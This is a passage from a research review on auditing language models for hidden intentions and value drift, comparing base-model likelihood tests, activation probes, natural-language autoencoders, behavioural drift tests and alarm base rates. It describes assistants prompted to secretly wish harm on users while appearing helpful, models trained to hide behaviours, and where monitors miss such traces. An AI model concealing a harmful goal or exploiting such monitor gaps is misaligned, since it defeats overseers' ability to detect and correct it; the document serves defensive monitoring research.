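*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows how faint evidence builds up over many answers. A small model, Olmo 3 7B, answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Its system prompt gave it "a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user" but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest. Amram removed answers that contained telltale words or that a judge model could tell from an ordinary assistant's.

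A base model then computed how likely each remaining answer was after two different descriptions of the assistant. The score of an answer x is

log P(x | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(x | ordinary assistant)

and the scores add up over answers. With 30 answers, the total separated the two sources with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram showed other models the two candidate prompts and asked which had produced each answer, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and the model that had written the answers 0.36. Neither beat guessing.

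The effect of adding answers is roughly predictable. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, summing k of them multiplies the separation by √k. In another of Amram's tests, the models wrote number sequences after being told to love owls or trains, and a single sequence gave an AUC of 0.62. That corresponds to 0.305 on the normal scale, so 30 sequences should give

Φ(√30 × 0.305) = Φ(1.67) ≈ 0.95

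and the measured value was 0.96. Working backwards, 0.94 for the secretly harmful assistant implies only about 0.61 for one answer. A check on single answers would have almost no chance against such a prompt, although 30 answers give it away.

So a probe that outperforms a prompted classifier may not outperform every check on the text. Here the text contained a trace of the prompt that the prompted classifiers did not use. But the method requires someone to write the description, which takes a good guess at the hidden prompt. It also detects the prompt's trace rather than a change in values. When Amram gave the prompted model chances to do harm, a judge rated it harmful no more often than the model without the prompt.

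### The same text with different computation

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ask, in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, whether an activation monitor needs the activations that produced the answer. Their main task involves a small prompted shift in moral judgement. Four models judged whether the writer of an online post had been in the wrong, after the user hinted at a verdict. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, and the researchers determined the correct answer by running the model without it.

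The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on after the model has answered and reads the activations of the whole exchange. Oldfield and colleagues trained it on roughly 7,000 to 8,000 exchanges. They then trained other monitors on altered versions of the same exchanges, using the labels from the original run.

| What the monitor uses | AUC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Original exchange | 0.96–0.98 |
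| Same text after a system prompt calling it a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text packed into one user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's confidence in its answer | 0.92–0.96 |
| The model's own reply when asked, with no training | 0.64–0.80 |

The monitors performed almost as well when the text stayed the same and only the computation changed. Performance with the original activations was 0.004 to 0.014 higher than with the better of the two same-text controls, and in one model the difference could be noise. The monitors could detect information outside the text, since in a separate check they learned to identify the sign of a random vector that the researchers had added to the activations.

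Paraphrasing reduced performance more, by 0.07 to 0.10, partly because it changed the model's behaviour. In about 14% to 16% of the examples, the hint changed the verdict under one wording but not the other, so the run given to the monitor should have had the opposite label. Every monitor did worse on these borderline examples, and the original activations often had a larger lead on them. The confidence measure's AUC was up to 0.275 lower on these examples than on the others.

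An auditor could therefore store the text of a conversation and run it through the model again later, with little loss. An outside reader might not do as well, because every control still passed the text through the same model, so the monitor could use how that model reacts. Every version also contained the hint, which a user who sees only the answer would not have.

### Facts that the text does not settle

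The rule that activations contain no more information than the input holds only for someone who knows the model's weights. Someone who doesn't know them can learn about them from the activations, as Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Whether a prompt changed an answer can depend on the weights, because two models can produce the same transcript even though the prompt swayed only one of them.

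Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions and hints, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In half of the cases, the model switched to the hinted option, while in the rest the hint matched the answer it would have given anyway. Both kinds of transcript show a hint naming a letter and the model choosing that letter, so they can be distinguished only by running the question without the hint.

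A linear probe separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 to 0.87 in Gemma 3 12B, depending on the question set. However, a probe could use a shortcut, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. Knowing the right answers is enough to reach an AUC of 0.82 on one of the sets. The shortcut fails on questions where the model's own answer was also wrong, and Qwen's probe still reached 0.84 on these, with a wide confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.96.

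The study mainly examines whether this information is preserved when an activation is described in words. A *natural language autoencoder* uses one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild but doesn't require the description to rule out a false account. The 465 descriptions for Qwen and the 630 for Gemma described the question and its topic, but none mentioned a hint.

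Denamganaï scored readers of these descriptions by

(AUC − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the reader's AUC when it gets a description from another conversation. No reader gained more than 8%, which with a floor of 0.5 means an AUC of 0.54. A readable description of an activation can therefore omit the influence an auditor is looking for, even when a probe finds it in the same activation. Denamganaï looked at only one position in the text, though, and had chosen it because the probe worked best there.

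A language model that read the question and the hint gained 17% on the Qwen cases where every hint was wrong, but only 4% on the equivalent Gemma cases. This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples might learn which hints tend to sway Qwen or Gemma.

*Advising or Convincing?* provides the strongest political example. On public policy, the small model Ministral 14B followed the user's stated lean almost perfectly, and its advice gave almost no sign of the model's own side. A probe still identified that side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. But the labels came from asking the model to choose, so an auditor could have learned the model's side by asking one more question, without access to activations.

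### A behavioural test with known precision

Such an auditor needs to know how small a change the questions can detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a test with a stated detection limit. Kaplan designed it for changes from fine-tuning, but the method also suits prompts. The self-interest part has 30 questions in six wordings each, on topics such as whether the model would turn down resources its task doesn't need. Each version of a model answers every wording twice, and a classifier labels the 360 answers as aligned or not.

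Comparing the two sets of answers from one version serves as a null test, since their true difference is zero. The measured difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers.

The smallest change the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. In a typical comparison with written reasoning switched on, that was 3.2 percentage points. Halving it to 1.6 points would take 120 questions instead of 30. When the test detects no change, the result includes how large a change could still be there.

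The table shows the change in aligned answers compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last row gives the movement along an internal direction for power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with reasoning, points | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Answers without reasoning, points | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
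| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At 75% harmful, the usual test of the model's answers found no change, although the internal reading had already shifted most of the way. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a change that doesn't show in ordinary answers. However, switching off the model's reasoning made the change visible in its answers too, without requiring access to its activations.

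The internal reading was also less specific than the checks on the text. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the reading, even though the model's answers became no less aligned. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. Without a matched harmless version for comparison, an auditor would have raised a false alarm.

Kaplan also tried a prompt that filled the conversation with 100 harmful medical answers, presented as the model's own. The model's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score with 100 correct answers. The model was reasoning throughout, so the test could have missed a shift like the one that reasoning hid in the fine-tuned versions.

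### How many alarms are correct

A central point of *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) is that a high AUC alone does not make an alarm usable. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the threshold and on how rare the problem is.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 shifts a model's values, and that a probe catches 90% of those and flags 1% of harmless prompts. Among 100,000 prompts:

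- 100 shift the model, and the probe flags 90 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 999 of them

The share of correct flags is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flags are false. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Even if a probe raised no false alarms in testing, an auditor would need about 3,300 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.09%. Kröger and Barkett's experiments used a few dozen controls, which is too few to establish this for their test.

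### Access, cost and delay

The methods differ most in what they require from the company that runs the model.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Work for one check | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The weights, and labelled examples | One pass over the prompt and a question | Before the first word of the answer |
| Kröger and Barkett's test | Answers, including an earlier batch | Repeated answers to about five questions | After the second batch |
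| Amram's test | Answers, any suitable base model, a guess at the hidden prompt | About 30 answers | After collecting the answers |
| Kaplan's test | Answers and a classifier | 360 answers per version for one trait | After collecting the answers |

Once built, a probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But it has to be checked again whenever the weights change. For a closed model, only the company and those it gives access to the activations can use a probe. The company can already read its own system prompt, so a probe would help it more with the many prompts its business customers write.

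Outside auditors mostly have to rely on a model's answers. Kröger and Barkett's method uses a service's own past as the baseline, so it cannot detect a slant that was there on the first day. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that answers alone cannot in general identify the cause of a shift, since a system prompt and a direct change to the word probabilities can have the same effect. Access to those probabilities, to the weights or to a reference copy of the model would narrow down the cause.

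Access to activations doesn't guarantee better results. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI agent's ability to find behaviours that researchers had trained into models, which were also trained not to admit them. The best tools used only the models' text. Tools that read activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and left it at about 34% on another. A prompt may affect a model differently from training, so this is only indirect evidence about prompt-induced stance shifts.

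When both the model's activations and its answers are available, a probe can select which prompts to test by sampling answers. In the example with 100,000 prompts, testing every prompt with 360 answers would take 36 million answers, while testing only the 1,089 that the probe flagged would take about 392,000. If this second test caught 95% of the real shifts among the flagged prompts and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, about 86 correct flags and 50 false ones would remain. About 63% of the flags would then be correct, compared with 8% for the probe alone.

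The second test would have to measure stance, because a test for any change in the answers would flag nearly every prompt that changes the model's tone. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but a harmless prompt that makes the model write like a partisan could cause a false positive in both.
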